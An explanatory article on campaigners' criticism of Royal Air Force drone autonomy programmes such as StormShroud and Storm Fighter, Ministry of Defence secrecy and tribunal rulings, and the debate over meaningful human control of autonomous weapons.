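# Criticism of Royal Air Force autonomy programmes by Drone Wars UK and Stop Killer Robots

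## Who are the critics, and which RAF programmes do they object to?

Since about 2020, Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) has been trying to equip its squadrons with drones that do part of their work without a person steering them. Some of this work has focused on swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another. StormShroud, a small drone that jams enemy radar, entered service in May 2025. The most ambitious project, which the government named Storm Fighter in July 2026, is an armed, jet-powered drone meant to fly with piloted fighters. The campaigning organisations Drone Wars UK and Stop Killer Robots oppose the direction of this work, and the Ministry of Defence (MoD) defends it.

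### The two organisations

Drone Wars UK began in spring 2010 as a small non-governmental organisation for research, education and campaigning, according to *Back from the Battlefield* (Jones, 2014), a report on domestic drones that the group published with the monitoring group Statewatch. Chris Cole is its director. Peter Burt, a researcher, wrote its 2018 report on British autonomous military systems, *Off the Leash*. The group is open about its politics. Cole (2025) criticised the source of new money for drones in the title of *Companies vying for share of purloined aid budget*.

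Drone Wars UK mostly reads strategies, budgets, tender notices and the trade press. It also sends freedom of information (FoI) requests, which oblige a public body to release records unless an exemption applies. In July 2023, for its *MoD AI projects list*, the group asked the MoD to name the "over 200" artificial intelligence research programmes that the department had said it was running, and reported on the response. It also keeps public tables of projects. In *UK Military AI Programmes*, which it last updated in May 2026, a few RAF entries give little more than a code name because the MoD released little else. This kind of research is good at establishing that a programme exists, what it costs and what officials want from it, but it can seldom show how a drone's software behaves in the air.

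Stop Killer Robots is much larger than Drone Wars UK and has a narrower aim. Non-governmental organisations set it up in 2012 to press for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and by September 2022 it had more than 180 member organisations in 66 countries (Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez et al., 2022, *Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities*). The proposed treaty would ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and weapons that target human beings, and would regulate other autonomous weapons. The UK campaign has a steering committee of five organisations: Amnesty International UK, Article 36, Drone Wars UK, the United Nations Association–UK (which hosts the campaign) and the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

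The coalition defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that detects a target with sensors and applies force to it without direct human approval at that moment, whether or not the weapon uses artificial intelligence. The definition excludes autonomy that does not involve force, such as a drone finding its own way home. One of the RAF's projects falls near the boundary between the two.

The two organisations overlap a good deal. Drone Wars UK states in *Killer Robots Are Coming Unless We Act Now!* that it was a founder member of both the international coalition and the UK campaign. Burt contributed to the UK campaign's report on universities, which also cites Burt's work for Drone Wars UK. If both bodies make the same point about a British drone, that is therefore weak evidence that they reached it independently. Drone Wars UK mostly follows individual British projects, while the coalition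 mostly argues about what the law should be.

### Swarms and the Alvina programme

The RAF's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, published in 2024, defines a swarm as a group of units that work towards a combined objective with "an element of shared intelligence". This is stricter than the common, loose use of the word for any large group of drones launched together. By the RAF's definition, fifty drones flying separate pre-set routes are not a swarm.

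The Rapid Capabilities Office, the RAF unit that tries to get new technology to the front line quickly, was responsible for swarm research under a programme called Alvina. In July 2020 it took part in a live trial with the defence company Leonardo. Janes reported that an undisclosed number of small drones carried a modified version of BriteCloud, a decoy Leonardo first designed to protect combat jets, and used it against ground radars standing in for an enemy's air defences. Leonardo said in EDR Magazine's *Leonardo electronic warfare capability* that the decoys worked together to cause as much confusion as possible and overwhelmed the radars with electronic noise. The company had programmed them to do this. The trial is therefore decent evidence of coordinated jamming, although this account comes from the jammer's manufacturer, and much weaker evidence that drones can work out a plan among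 themselves.

According to Janes, Air Chief Marshal Sir Mike Wigston, then head of the RAF, told a London conference that 216 Squadron, the service's drone test unit, had "proved beyond doubt" the usefulness of swarming drones under Alvina. He said the aim was to declare the capability operational in little over a year. The RAF missed that target, and The Aviationist's *UK Reveals StormShroud Electronic Warfare Drone* (2025) reports that the squadron had not completed any drone testing as of 2024. Jennings (2022) reported that by autumn 2022 the MoD was treating Alvina as a source of lessons for a new low-cost drone project.

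In late 2026 an RAF swarm in the strict sense still looks like an ambition. The government promises "AI-enabled swarms" in its four-year Defence Investment Plan, published around the start of July 2026. But Robert Tollast of the defence think tank RUSI argues in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that today's technology amounts to one operator controlling many drones. He isn't dismissing that technology, since a 2007 study predicted that one person could never reliably handle more than five vehicles, and a hundred is now possible. The closest the RAF has recently come to demonstrating a swarm was in December 2025, when it flew several StormShrouds at once in an exercise on Salisbury Plain.

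### StormShroud

StormShroud combines two existing products, Tekever's small AR3 drone and Leonardo's BriteStorm jammer. The drone has a wingspan of 3.5 metres, cruises at 46 knots (about 85 km/h), takes off from a catapult and lands by parachute onto an airbag. StormShroud entered service on 2 May 2025 with an initial £19 million of funding, and 216 Squadron operates it with help from the RAF Regiment, the service's ground troops. Jennings's *UK fields StormShroud unmanned aerial decoy for suppression of enemy air defences* notes that the MoD has not disclosed how many it bought. The RAF's *StormShroud arrival marks the future of UK Air Combat Power* says the project took a year from the endorsement of an urgent requirement to delivery.

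StormShroud is used for electronic warfare, which means using radio signals to jam, deceive or detect an enemy's radars and communications. A radar sends out a pulse of radio energy and detects the echo. The delay gives the target's distance, and the direction of the beam gives its bearing. An air-defence battery typically searches the sky with one radar, then tracks a chosen target precisely enough to guide a missile to it. A jammer can help a pilot by interfering at either stage, drowning the echo in noise or sending back false echoes that suggest aircraft where there are none.

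Distance makes this easier than it sounds. The radar's pulse has to travel out to the aircraft and back, weakening both ways, so the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of the aircraft's distance. The jammer's signal makes only a one-way trip and falls with the square. Other things being equal:

jamming ÷ echo ∝ R⁴ ÷ (σ × D²)

R and D are the distances from the radar to the piloted aircraft and to the jammer, respectively, and σ measures how well the aircraft reflects radar. A jammer at a quarter of the distance needs only a sixteenth of the power, so even a drone small enough to launch from a catapult can be useful. Breaking Defense calls BriteStorm a "stand-in" jammer, meaning it goes in close while the expensive aircraft stays back.

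By the same formula, when the jet halves its distance to the radar, its echo becomes sixteen times stronger, so at some point the echo shows through the noise. Jamming gives the pilot of a Typhoon or F-35B time to get close enough to release a weapon before the battery can fire with any confidence. ADS's *UK-made RAF drones become operational* (2025) describes the aim as letting combat aircraft "attack targets unseen". Harding (2025), in *UK launches radar-jamming drone to help 'protect European security'*, describes StormShroud as flying ahead of crewed fighters on missions against air defences. A fast jet travels roughly ten times as fast as the drone, so the drone would have to set off well beforehand to be in position when the jets arrive.

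StormShroud apparently has little autonomy so far. The RAF calls it the first of its autonomous collaborative platforms (ACPs), its term for drones that show autonomous behaviour and work together with other aircraft. But in *StormShroud Takes Flight*, an account of test flying from June 2025 to February 2026, the RAF wrote that work had "begun" on the advanced autonomy that would make such aircraft "truly game-changing". StormShroud also carries a jammer where an armed drone would carry a missile, and it helps other aircraft to apply force, so it falls at or beyond the edge of the coalition's definition of an autonomous weapon.

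### From Mosquito to Storm Fighter

"Loyal wingman" is an older name for a larger drone that accompanies a piloted combat aircraft and takes orders from it. The RAF now considers the term outdated and classes these drones as ACPs. Armed versions are usually called collaborative combat aircraft, the American term.

Britain's first serious attempt was Project Mosquito, a £30 million effort to build a demonstrator with Northrop Grumman's British arm and the Belfast unit of Spirit AeroSystems. The demonstrator never flew. The MoD announced the cancellation on 24 June 2022 and Janes (2022) reported it within days, so FlightGlobal cannot be right that the work ended in mid-2023. The later date may come from the original schedule, which had Mosquito flying by the end of 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *The UK killed its Project Mosquito drone program*.

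The Ministry of Defence's official reason, given in *Royal Air Force Rapid Capabilities Office announce review of Project Mosquito*, was that analysis suggested smaller, cheaper drones were better value. Wigston added that the RAF wanted systems it could field much sooner. An officer told AIN (2022) that two-thirds of the budget was still unspent.

What replaced Mosquito was a plan for a whole range of aircraft. The 2024 strategy sorts ACPs into three tiers by how much their loss would matter:

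- Tier 1 drones are disposable and last for one or a very few missions. StormShroud sits at the upper end of this tier.
- Tier 2 drones are "attritable": the RAF expects them to survive a mission but can accept losing some.
- Tier 3 drones are valuable enough that losing them would change how the RAF fights.

The RAF planned to be operating Tier 1 drones by the end of 2024 but missed that date by about four months. It wants Tier 2 drones to be a critical part of its combat force by 2030. The strategy's objectives include carrying out assigned tasks "without continuous human control" and recognising targets automatically with onboard sensors. These objectives are for the whole family of drones rather than any particular aircraft.

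The larger, armed part of that plan has become Storm Fighter. Shephard Media traces its development from Mosquito's immediate successor through a second batch of ACP work. Luke Pollard, the defence readiness minister, announced the name in July 2026 and said the drones would be both "guardian angel" and "attack dog" to British jets, according to Breaking Defense's *Storm Fighter*. On the same day, the RAF disclosed plans for Storm Chrome, an electronic attack drone, and Storm Fire, a one-way attack drone with a range of about 1,000 miles.

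The Defence Investment Plan gives Storm Fighter an initial £300 million. Before any contract for a fleet, the RAF will test a demonstrator, Brontanax, which BAE Systems unveiled at the Farnborough Airshow on 22 July 2026. It is about the size of a Hawk training jet, and BAE has put hundreds of millions of pounds of its own money into it, according to Young (2026), in *UK's BAE enters uncrewed fighter competition with 'Brontanax'*. BAE's targets for the aircraft, which had not yet flown, are 70 to 80 per cent of a fighter's capabilities at under a quarter of the cost, or around $25 million each. BAE has already built one at its Warton plant, and Jennings (2026), in *Farnborough 2026*, reported that the RAF plans to fly it in 2027, with an operational aircraft to follow around the end of the decade.

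BAE's Brontanax has not won the Storm Fighter order, and Boeing is offering its Ghost Bat. At BAE's price, £300 million would buy about 16 Brontanax aircraft, with nothing left for development. Shephard Media estimates an eventual requirement of 490 drones for some $3.2 billion, or about $6.5 million each, which assumes a far cheaper aircraft than Brontanax. Großwald's *BAE Brontanax Aims at the GBP 300 Million Storm Fighter* describes a Typhoon pilot or a mission commander operating the drone from a distance. That leaves open how much of an attack the software would carry out between instructions.

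### What the critics have said about each project

Drone Wars UK has written most directly about the loyal wingman programmes. In September 2023 it described British and American plans as a push for "AI attack drones", and in June 2024 it went through the new RAF strategy tier by tier. Both pieces appear in its *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms*. The group was also quick to cover Storm Fighter. Its *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), a long survey of military spending, covers the name, the £300 million and the two rival aircraft. The passage is short and more descriptive than argumentative.

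The critics say very little about StormShroud. Drone Wars UK's *An Overview of British Drone and Drone Development Programmes* (July 2025) notes in one neutral sentence that the drone has entered service, and the group's 2026 survey mentions it only as an example of a smaller ACP. Criticism of the drone therefore has to be inferred from what the group says about ACPs in general. The critics discuss swarms more often, but usually as a type of technology. Drone Wars UK lists them among the developments that make armed drones a "gateway" to autonomous weapons, and the UK campaign's university report counts swarming research among the signs of its highest risk rating. Neither passage singles out Alvina.

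Drone Wars UK says that the MoD keeps most details of the RAF's autonomous collaborative platforms (ACPs) secret and refuses to describe some RAF artificial intelligence projects at all. Drone Wars UK and Stop Killer Robots both say that British policy does not guarantee meaningful human control, by which they mean that a person understands the weapon, knows the situation and can foresee and limit what the weapon will do. Both also fear that faster, more autonomous weapons will make conflicts escalate more easily. Drone Wars UK argues that the RAF designed ACPs for attack from the outset and that this feeds an arms race.

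## How much does the Ministry of Defence disclose?

Drone Wars UK has taken the objection to MoD secrecy furthest, filing FoI requests and appeals and going to a tribunal several times. Its best-documented case about RAF autonomy concerns 216 Squadron. The squadron now flies StormShroud, but the RAF set it up to work on drone swarms, and senior people made claims about it that the MoD later had trouble supporting.

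### 216 Squadron

In a speech on 11 February 2019 Gavin Williamson, then defence secretary, promised "swarm squadrons" of networked drones that would confuse and overwhelm enemy air defences. He said they could be in operation by the end of that year, at a cost of around £7 million, according to BBC News' *Gavin Williamson*. UK Defence Journal's *Gavin Williamson lays out defence plans for a Global Britain* (2019) reports that the MoD corrected him almost at once, saying the drones would take a three-year programme. It is therefore a little unfair to hold the RAF to Williamson's date, but on the MoD's own timetable something should have existed by early 2022.

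The RAF revived 216 Squadron on 1 April 2020 as its experimental swarm unit. Fifteen months later, in *The Chief of the Air Staff's speech*, Wigston (2021) told air chiefs that the squadron had "proved beyond doubt" the value of swarms. He said "we" had exercised swarms of more than 20 very cheap drones "to brilliant effect", and that he wanted more than one squadron of them.

Drone Wars UK then asked the MoD what drones 216 Squadron had and what it had tested. The MoD refused to answer, citing commercial confidentiality. After an appeal, it admitted that the squadron "has not conducted any UAV [uncrewed aircraft] tests" since its revival. It also disclosed that the squadron had four people. Drone Wars UK's *Smoke and mirrors* (2022) compared these answers with Wigston's speech and concluded that the squadron "appears to have done very little".

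The refusal looks poorly justified in hindsight. Releasing a list of the squadron's equipment might conceivably have affected a supplier's interests, but the squadron had no commercially sensitive test results to protect because it had not tested anything.

In *Chief of the Air Staff speech at Global Air & Space Chiefs' Conference*, delivered on 14 July 2022, Wigston gave what amounted to a reply. He said that over three years the squadron "will have trialled" five drone types in 13 trials, "alongside" the Rapid Capabilities Office, the MoD's science laboratory (Dstl) and industry. "Will have" leaves it unclear how many of the trials had taken place, and the three-year period began well before the squadron was revived. Drone Wars UK added the figures to its article and accepted that they "squared the circle" somewhat, since the squadron could have been present at trials that others conducted.

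In the same speech, Wigston announced that the RAF had declared on 28 March 2022 that 216 Squadron had demonstrated "an operationally useful and relevant capability", using drones the service already had. The group's update left this out. The declaration came almost exactly three years after the MoD had promised a three-year programme. Wigston didn't say what the capability was, and it is hard to see how a squadron of four that had run no tests demonstrated it alone.

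In 2024, the Scottish National Party MP Stewart McDonald also asked how many tests and trials the squadron had carried out. The procurement minister, James Cartlidge, went further than the FoI response in his answer of 4 March, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2024). He said there had been "no completed tests or trials conducted either in-house or with industry". Members of the squadron had attended several technical demonstrations with Dstl as military advisers. A trial of the Koios drone, planned for June 2023, had not taken place because of "competing resource priorities". The squadron had not recommended any drones for purchase.

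The RAF disputed the minister's account. In Forces News' *RAF denies drone trials squadron has conducted zero tests since reforming*, a spokesperson said that the service had been involved in testing drones, but that industry had "generated and completed" the trials because manufacturers owned the equipment. The MoD gave the same explanation in Breaking Defense's *UK drone test squadron fails to register a single test*, but declined to comment on Wigston's promise of further squadrons. By then, according to The Times, the unit had three full-time members and four part-time reservists.

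Most of these statements can be reconciled if people from 216 Squadron attended trials that companies and Dstl ran, since the squadron would then have "conducted" none and the RAF would still have been "involved". But that does not explain why Cartlidge had ruled out completed trials "with industry" as well as in-house ones, or why he described as only "several technical demonstrations" what Wigston had called 13 trials. None of the later explanations supports the 2021 claim that the squadron itself had proved something.

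The FoI finding doesn't show that nobody in Britain had flown a swarm. Drone Wars UK itself cited Leonardo's 2020 trial with the Rapid Capabilities Office and a January 2021 demonstration in which Blue Bear Research, a British company, flew 20 networked drones with Dstl funding. Wigston may well have meant the Blue Bear demonstration, since he credited Dstl and "specialist industry partners", but he didn't identify it.

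The case is good evidence of secrecy, but the MoD's refusal to disclose information hid how slowly it was moving, whereas campaigners usually worry that the military is hiding how fast it is moving. An outside group with no access to the squadron discovered the slow progress. Both worries have the same cause. If the MoD won't say what a unit has tested, Parliament can't tell whether the unit is running an advanced weapons programme or consists of four people at RAF Waddington.

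The squadron's job has since changed. Pollard told Parliament in October 2024 that 744 Naval Air Squadron would take over drone testing and that 216 Squadron would operate ACPs from 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2024). In June 2025, 216 Squadron made its first in-service StormShroud flight, at the Spadeadam ranges.

The RAF has become more forthcoming now that it has a working aircraft to show. It has published where and in which months the squadron flew, and has mentioned that some of its reservists come from the drone industry. The MoD was less open about how many aircraft it had bought, as Breaking Defense noted, but FlightGlobal reported an initial order of 24.

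### The missing AI programmes

The MoD's figure of "over 200" AI programmes came from its 2022 AI strategy. Burt asked for their titles on 12 August 2022. The MoD replied on 11 January 2023 with a list of 73.

The Ministry of Defence (2023) explained in its letter that it had never had a list of 200, although those two numbers make it look as if it hid nearly two-thirds of its AI work. Its 2019 survey had found about 140 activities across the armed forces and their support organisations. Some of those had since ended and others had begun, and the survey had left out some back-office projects. Officials based the figure of "at least 200" on their "understanding of the totality of activity" in the department. They wrote that they kept no central list because AI might be used almost anywhere.

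The shortfall has two causes of roughly equal size. About 67 names were apparently on the 2019 list, but the MoD blacked them out. The other 60 or more had never been on any list, which is embarrassing in a different way because the MoD had published a figure in a national strategy that it could not itemise. Drone Wars UK's *MoD AI projects list shows UK is developing technology* reported the MoD's explanation, so the group can't fairly be accused of presenting the whole gap as concealment.

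For the 67 or so, the MoD relied on two exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. Section 26 covers information whose release would harm the capability, effectiveness or security of the armed forces, and section 27 covers harm to relations with other countries. Both require officials to weigh the public interest in disclosure. The MoD wrote that it had done so and decided to withhold the information, but that explaining its reasoning further "would in itself be harmful", which leaves a requester with very little to challenge. It also declined to confirm or deny whether it held any more information connected with the security services.

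The 73 projects on the released list include "Multi-Domain Integrated Swarm" and early work on the RAF's next fighter, but also predictive maintenance for Chinook helicopters, a virtual agent for personnel administration, a coding scheme and "Antibiotics, Antibodies & Autophagy". Drone Wars UK argues that many of the projects are building blocks for autonomous weapons, which can't be confirmed or ruled out from the titles alone. Alvina, which the RAF chief had praised in public, is not on the list. The MoD may have withheld it, or may not have counted it as AI in 2019.

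In May 2026, Drone Wars UK compiled its own list of 26 programmes that it considers central to using AI in warfighting. Most of the army and navy entries include the project's purpose. Drone Wars UK attributes three programmes to the RAF alone, and for two of them, Deep Thought and Omnia, the list gives little more than a code name. The MoD had initially refused to name Deep Thought but later did so. It named Omnia in an FoI response to the newspaper Metro and again in one to Drone Wars UK in October 2025, but did not describe it in either.

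Drone Wars UK is inconsistent about which service a third programme, Organon, belongs to. *Killing By Code*, the article that launched the group's dataset, lists Organon as one of three RAF programmes that the MoD refused to describe, but the dataset lists it as an army programme. The dataset is probably more reliable here because its entry cites Metro's FoI release, which would leave two undescribed RAF programmes. Drone Wars UK also mentions a £2 billion contract with a supplier called Omnia to train soldiers, but nothing connects that contract with the RAF project of the same name.

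A code name reveals little about a programme's purpose. Given the 2023 list, Deep Thought could as easily be software for scheduling engine repairs as for choosing targets. That uncertainty is also the problem with the MoD's position, since a sentence on the purpose of each programme would let outsiders discard the harmless ones. The department has written such sentences for comparable army and navy projects, including some concerned with finding targets. Outsiders cannot tell whether these two RAF programmes are unusually sensitive or Air Command is unusually reticent.

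### The argument for secrecy

The MoD has set out its reasons for withholding information most fully in disputes with Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, before the First-tier Tribunal. The tribunal hears appeals against decisions by the Information Commissioner, the FoI regulator. All of these disputes are about Reaper, a large armed drone that a crew flies by remote control, not an autonomy project. The First-tier Tribunal (2023) noted that Reaper "has no automated means of releasing and guiding a weapon". But the MoD's arguments are general enough that it could also apply them to newer drones.

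Cole has repeatedly failed to make the MoD release information about its drones. In 2017 he sought to find out how many Reapers were deployed against Islamic State and where they were. The MoD had released the equivalent information about piloted aircraft, but an RAF officer argued that it was "generic" and the drone figures were "specific". Drone Wars UK called this distinction "less than clear" in *Information tribunal dismisses Drone Wars appeal over British drone secrecy* (2017).

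The next case began in January 2020, when Cole asked where and how often Reapers had flown in 2019 outside Operation Shader, Britain's part in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Ministers were refusing to answer MPs' questions on the same subject. The tribunal ruled against Cole in May 2023, nearly fifteen months after it heard the case.

The tribunal relied on what it called the mosaic effect, in which an enemy combines a fact that looks harmless with others it already holds until a pattern emerges. The number of flights would indicate how heavily Britain was using the aircraft, and a location could suggest that British troops were nearby. Cole offered to accept a range of numbers and a broad region, but the tribunal thought even that would give too much away. It also thought ambiguity was diplomatically useful, because a government can ignore a British flight it doesn't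 officially know about but might have to react if the flight were publicly confirmed.

For years the MoD gave Cole quarterly statistics on Reaper and Typhoon operations. According to Drone Wars UK's *The UK's forgotten war* (2025), the MoD stressed Reaper's role in gathering intelligence, but the figures showed that drones at times carried out between a third and a half of British air strikes. The figures also revealed strikes that the MoD had never announced. In early 2023 the MoD refused most of Cole's request for the October to December 2022 statistics, releasing only the total missions and hours flown. Cole appealed, and the hearing took place in September 2024.

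The MoD's witness, Group Captain Redican, argued that the threat had changed. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made a war between states more likely, and Iran had become more influential in the Middle East. Such opponents could analyse scraps of data far better than Islamic State could. He also said Britain was carrying out far fewer strikes than in 2016, so each one was less "hidden in the noise". When a monthly total covers only one strike, an enemy may be able to match it to a particular explosion. Protector, Reaper's successor, would use similar tactics, so old data would still be useful to an enemy. Redican said the MoD had to draw "a line in the sand", and he thought it should have done so earlier.

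Cole replied that the figures were monthly totals, released months late, and that Redican had conceded they revealed little on their own. Russia and Syria had watched British aircraft in the same airspace for years. The MoD had answered the same questions one quarter earlier.

The Information Commissioner asked the MoD for evidence that its earlier releases had done damage. The MoD replied that the information "cannot be directly linked to harm" to British forces in their current operations, but added in the same sentence that the releases had revealed details of a system Britain might use elsewhere against a more sophisticated enemy. Drone Wars UK's *Drone Wars urges transparency and public oversight of UK military operations* includes both parts of the reply. The group's *Challenging increased secrecy around Britain's military programmes* wrongly says the MoD confirmed that "no harm had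 ever occurred" from any disclosure to Drone Wars UK.

The First-tier Tribunal dismissed the appeal on 16 December 2024. Its decision, *Cole v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2024), sets out the reasons it was willing to publish, with others in a closed annex. The judge and two members held that the MoD was forecasting a risk and did not need to prove past harm. They thought the danger had grown gradually and that the MoD could probably have refused earlier requests too. Cole had used the statistics to find gaps in the MoD's published accounts of strikes, and the tribunal treated this as an illustration of how an enemy might piece facts together.

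They accepted that the public interest in the use of armed drones was "substantial", but reasoned that even a low risk can outweigh it where lives are at stake. They also relied on other forms of scrutiny. The MoD published statements about individual strikes, and parliamentary committees could see restricted material.

The ruling is a clear win for the MoD, but it isn't an independent finding that the statistics were dangerous. Case law requires the tribunal to think hard before overriding the government's sincere view on national security. Cole could see only 15 of the 50 paragraphs in Redican's statement, although the tribunal had the full version. The Commissioner's barrister questioned Redican in the closed session, which is some protection but not the same as cross-examination by an informed opponent.

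Reliance on the press and Parliament for scrutiny is open to question. Drone Wars UK says that a British drone strike in Syria in June 2025 became public only because an MoD spokesperson told The Sun. A House of Lords committee spent ten months examining AI in weapons and considered the MoD's claim that transparency was central to its approach. Drone Wars UK's *Outdragon revealed* quotes the committee's conclusion that "we have not found this yet to be the case".

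The MoD's argument carries over to the RAF's autonomous drones better for some kinds of information than for others. It applies well to StormShroud's jamming techniques, since an enemy who knew them could adjust its radars, and reasonably well to where the drones are operating. It applies badly to whether 216 Squadron had tested anything, and it is doubtful for a one-line description of Deep Thought. In the 2023 case, the tribunal agreed that the principles governing drone use differ from the details of a particular deployment, and that only the details have to stay out of open debate.

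In a more recent case, Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, sought records of how the MoD had assessed the one civilian death it admits to causing in its campaign against Islamic State. The MoD won again, in a verdict reported in January 2026. But according to Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm 'risks undermining public confidence'*, the judges criticised the absence of "any published procedure at all" for handling civilian harm. The case did not concern autonomy either, but the same distinction would let the MoD keep a drone's tactics secret while publishing the rules for what its software may do without a person's approval.

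## Would a human really control these aircraft?

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence (MoD) promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The MoD deliberately left this general rule loose. Campaigners want "meaningful human control" and have tried to specify what that would require.

### Two standards

In *Written Evidence (AIW0008)*, sent to the House of Lords committee on AI in weapons in April 2023, Burt asked for an operator who understands the weapon and the consequences of using it. The UK campaign also wants limits on the weapon's task. In a November 2020 letter to the defence secretary, which Article 36 published, it asked for human control over where a system operates, for how long and against what targets.

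The limits on area and duration let a commander find out roughly who is in the search area and still have current information when the weapon fires. A commander can do this for one valley over ten minutes, but not for a whole province over a day. The limit on targets concerns the "target profile", the pattern of sensor readings that triggers an attack. Someone who doesn't know the profile can't predict what else might match it.

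Burt would go further and ban autonomous weapons whose target profiles come from machine learning, because he thinks humans cannot effectively control them. Such a ban would be a serious obstacle for the RAF, which wants its ACPs to recognise targets with onboard sensors, since machine learning is the obvious way to do this.

The MoD argues that it needs flexibility because fixed rules go out of date. Burt quotes its wish to avoid "self-imposed limitations which would risk being arbitrary, constraining, and habitually out-dated", and takes this as a sign that safeguards come second. But there is a reasonable argument for flexibility, and *Off the Leash* (Burt, 2018) gives a good example. Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships, can shoot at incoming missiles when a person would be too slow to respond. It has one task and works in uncluttered surroundings under human supervision. Phalanx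 would be useless if someone had to approve every shot, but it would be reckless to give an armed drone the same freedom over a town.

Christian Enemark, who studies international politics at the University of Southampton, reads the MoD's wording fairly generously in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*. Enemark argues that the word "appropriate" implies that not just any human involvement will do. The same policy commits the MoD to avoiding a "responsibility gap" between a system that takes decisions and the commanders who answer for them.

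The UK campaign's first reaction was mixed. Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* welcomed the MoD's acceptance that some weapons would be unacceptable and that ethics as well as law should decide which. It also welcomed the MoD's decision to drop an older definition of autonomy, which campaign members considered close to science fiction. But it complained that the new phrase "could mean almost anything". The policy did not mention limits on time and area or an understanding of target profiles, and it did not say whether a machine may fire automatically at people. Drone Wars UK later called the phrase "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

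That complaint goes a little too far, because a weapon that chose and attacked targets with no human involvement would clearly break the rule. But it is right about nearly all weapons with some human involvement. An outsider can't use the phrase to work out whether a given design is forbidden, and it isn't obvious that an RAF officer could either. In September 2022 a member of the Lords asked how the MoD would elaborate on it to give officers operational guidance, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). The campaigners' standard also has gaps, because they don't say how large an area is too large or how well a pilot has to understand an image classifier.

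The government and the campaign both use the language of human control. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes the 2022 policy as promising "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement". In 2020 the campaign praised the government for contributing useful material on human control to United Nations talks, but worried that officials were thinking mostly about control during research and development. It wanted more attention to decisions on the battlefield. In its January 2021 reply, the government agreed that human control should be the focus of the talks. According to the campaign, when asked what humanitarian benefits automated targeting would bring, the government offered only a general statement about legal compliance.

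In its December 2023 report, the Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon. The government declined, and in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* it pointed instead to its work with allies on international norms for military AI.

More detailed rules on dependable AI, known as JSP 936, followed in November 2024. According to The Cove, their standard is "appropriate human oversight", which is no more precise than the 2022 wording. *JSP 936 Part 1* says the UK Ministry of Defence (MoD) must "learn by doing" so that it does not "inadvertently handicap" research. Senior officers must now ensure that their organisations have procedures for applying the MoD's ethical principles. The MoD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) assessed how mature those arrangements were and described them as "the start of a journey".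 Good procedures would help, but an assessment of this kind can't show whether a Typhoon pilot could stop a particular drone in time.

### The building blocks

*Off the Leash* accuses the MoD of paying for the parts of a fully autonomous weapon while denying that it planned to build one. In 2018 the MoD said that Britain had no such weapons and "no intention of developing them".

Burt divides a drone's functions into "non-critical" ones, such as navigation, landing and avoiding collisions, and "critical" ones, which involve selecting a target and releasing a weapon. Drones improve one function at a time, Burt argues, so a software upgrade could turn a remotely piloted aircraft into one that flies itself, and a later upgrade could let it pick targets. Burt looked for British research on each function and found plenty. The MoD's science laboratory, Dstl, spent about £14.4 million on uncrewed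 aircraft in 2015–16. One project it funded aimed to let a high-flying drone identify a target and hand it over to a smaller drone for tracking. In another, a single operator would run four swarm missions at once with help from an on-screen assistant.

His main example is Taranis, a stealthy experimental jet drone built by BAE Systems. The MoD and industry split its cost of more than £200 million, and it began flying in Australia in 2013. A BAE flight-test engineer described three flight modes. In automatic mode, it followed set waypoints, much like an airliner on autopilot. In autonomous mode, it planned its own route inside a permitted area and searched for a target. Manual mode was a backup.

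Burt writes that Taranis also "appears to have the capacity" to attack targets autonomously, but the evidence for this is thinner. BAE's leaflet describes the drone finding targets "for verification by mission command". Burt relies largely on press interviews in 2016, including one with BAE's programme manager, Clive Marrison, who thought it "highly likely" that British rules would go on requiring a person to decide on targets but added that the rules "could change". According to Burt, the project was proceeding on the basis that Britain might one day need an autonomous strike capability. This is decent evidence that BAE wanted to keep the option open, but it doesn't show that Taranis could attack by itself. The aircraft was a demonstrator that BAE never meant to put into production.

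In The Independent's *UK government developing flying 'killer robots', investigation reveals*, the MoD said it had no intent to develop weapons that work "entirely without human input" and that its weapons would "always be under human control". The first assurance is weak because even a drone that chose its own victims would have human input if someone had switched it on. The second is much stronger, though Burt points out that MoD doctrine described it as "current" policy, which a later government could change.

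The MoD's older definition of an autonomous system made the denial easier still, because it covered only systems that could understand "higher-level intent" and decide on a course of action without human oversight. No such machine existed, so the MoD could promise not to build one while funding almost anything short of it. In April 2018 a Lords committee on AI called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of other governments and asked for a new one by the end of the year. Ministers refused that June. Burt was right about the definition, and the MoD more or less conceded the point when its 2022 policy left the old wording out.

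The component technologies are weaker evidence of the aircraft's purpose. Software that avoids collisions or recognises vehicles is just as useful to an unarmed surveillance drone, and much of it comes from civilian research. Burt also quotes senior officers who were keen on autonomy, but one was a navy admiral talking about autonomy in general and another was a retired general predicting that the temptation would be "terrific", and neither was announcing a plan. Burt expected a trend towards "supervised autonomy" and accepted that people still controlled the use of force by armed drones at the time.

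The most telling evidence in the report may be a 2011 MoD doctrine note, which predicted that uncrewed aircraft would inevitably become able to "independently locate and attack mobile targets", though probably not much before 2030. The note was a forecast, not a decision to build such aircraft, but it shows that the MoD expected the component technologies to be combined. The forecast date is also close to when the RAF hopes to have an operational Storm Fighter.

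### What air defence crews could control

The MoD usually answers that a person will be supervising. *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), by the academics Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, examines how well such supervision works in weapons that armed forces have used for decades. It catalogues 28 air defence systems and looks closely at accidents involving four. Drone Wars UK collaborated on the publication and Burt commented on drafts, so his later use of it isn't independent support.

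Bode and Watts argue that as computers take over detecting, tracking and classifying aircraft, the operator's job gradually changes from doing these tasks to watching a screen. In a crisis, the operator may have only seconds to judge whether the computer is right, without having followed how it reached its answer. Bode and Watts call such roles "minimal but impossibly complex". They conclude that an operator needs to understand how the system picks targets, know what is happening around it, and have a real chance to question its choice.

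Burt told the Lords committee that speed, complexity and the demands on operators were the main causes of five shoot-downs. Some of the cases fit this explanation better than others.

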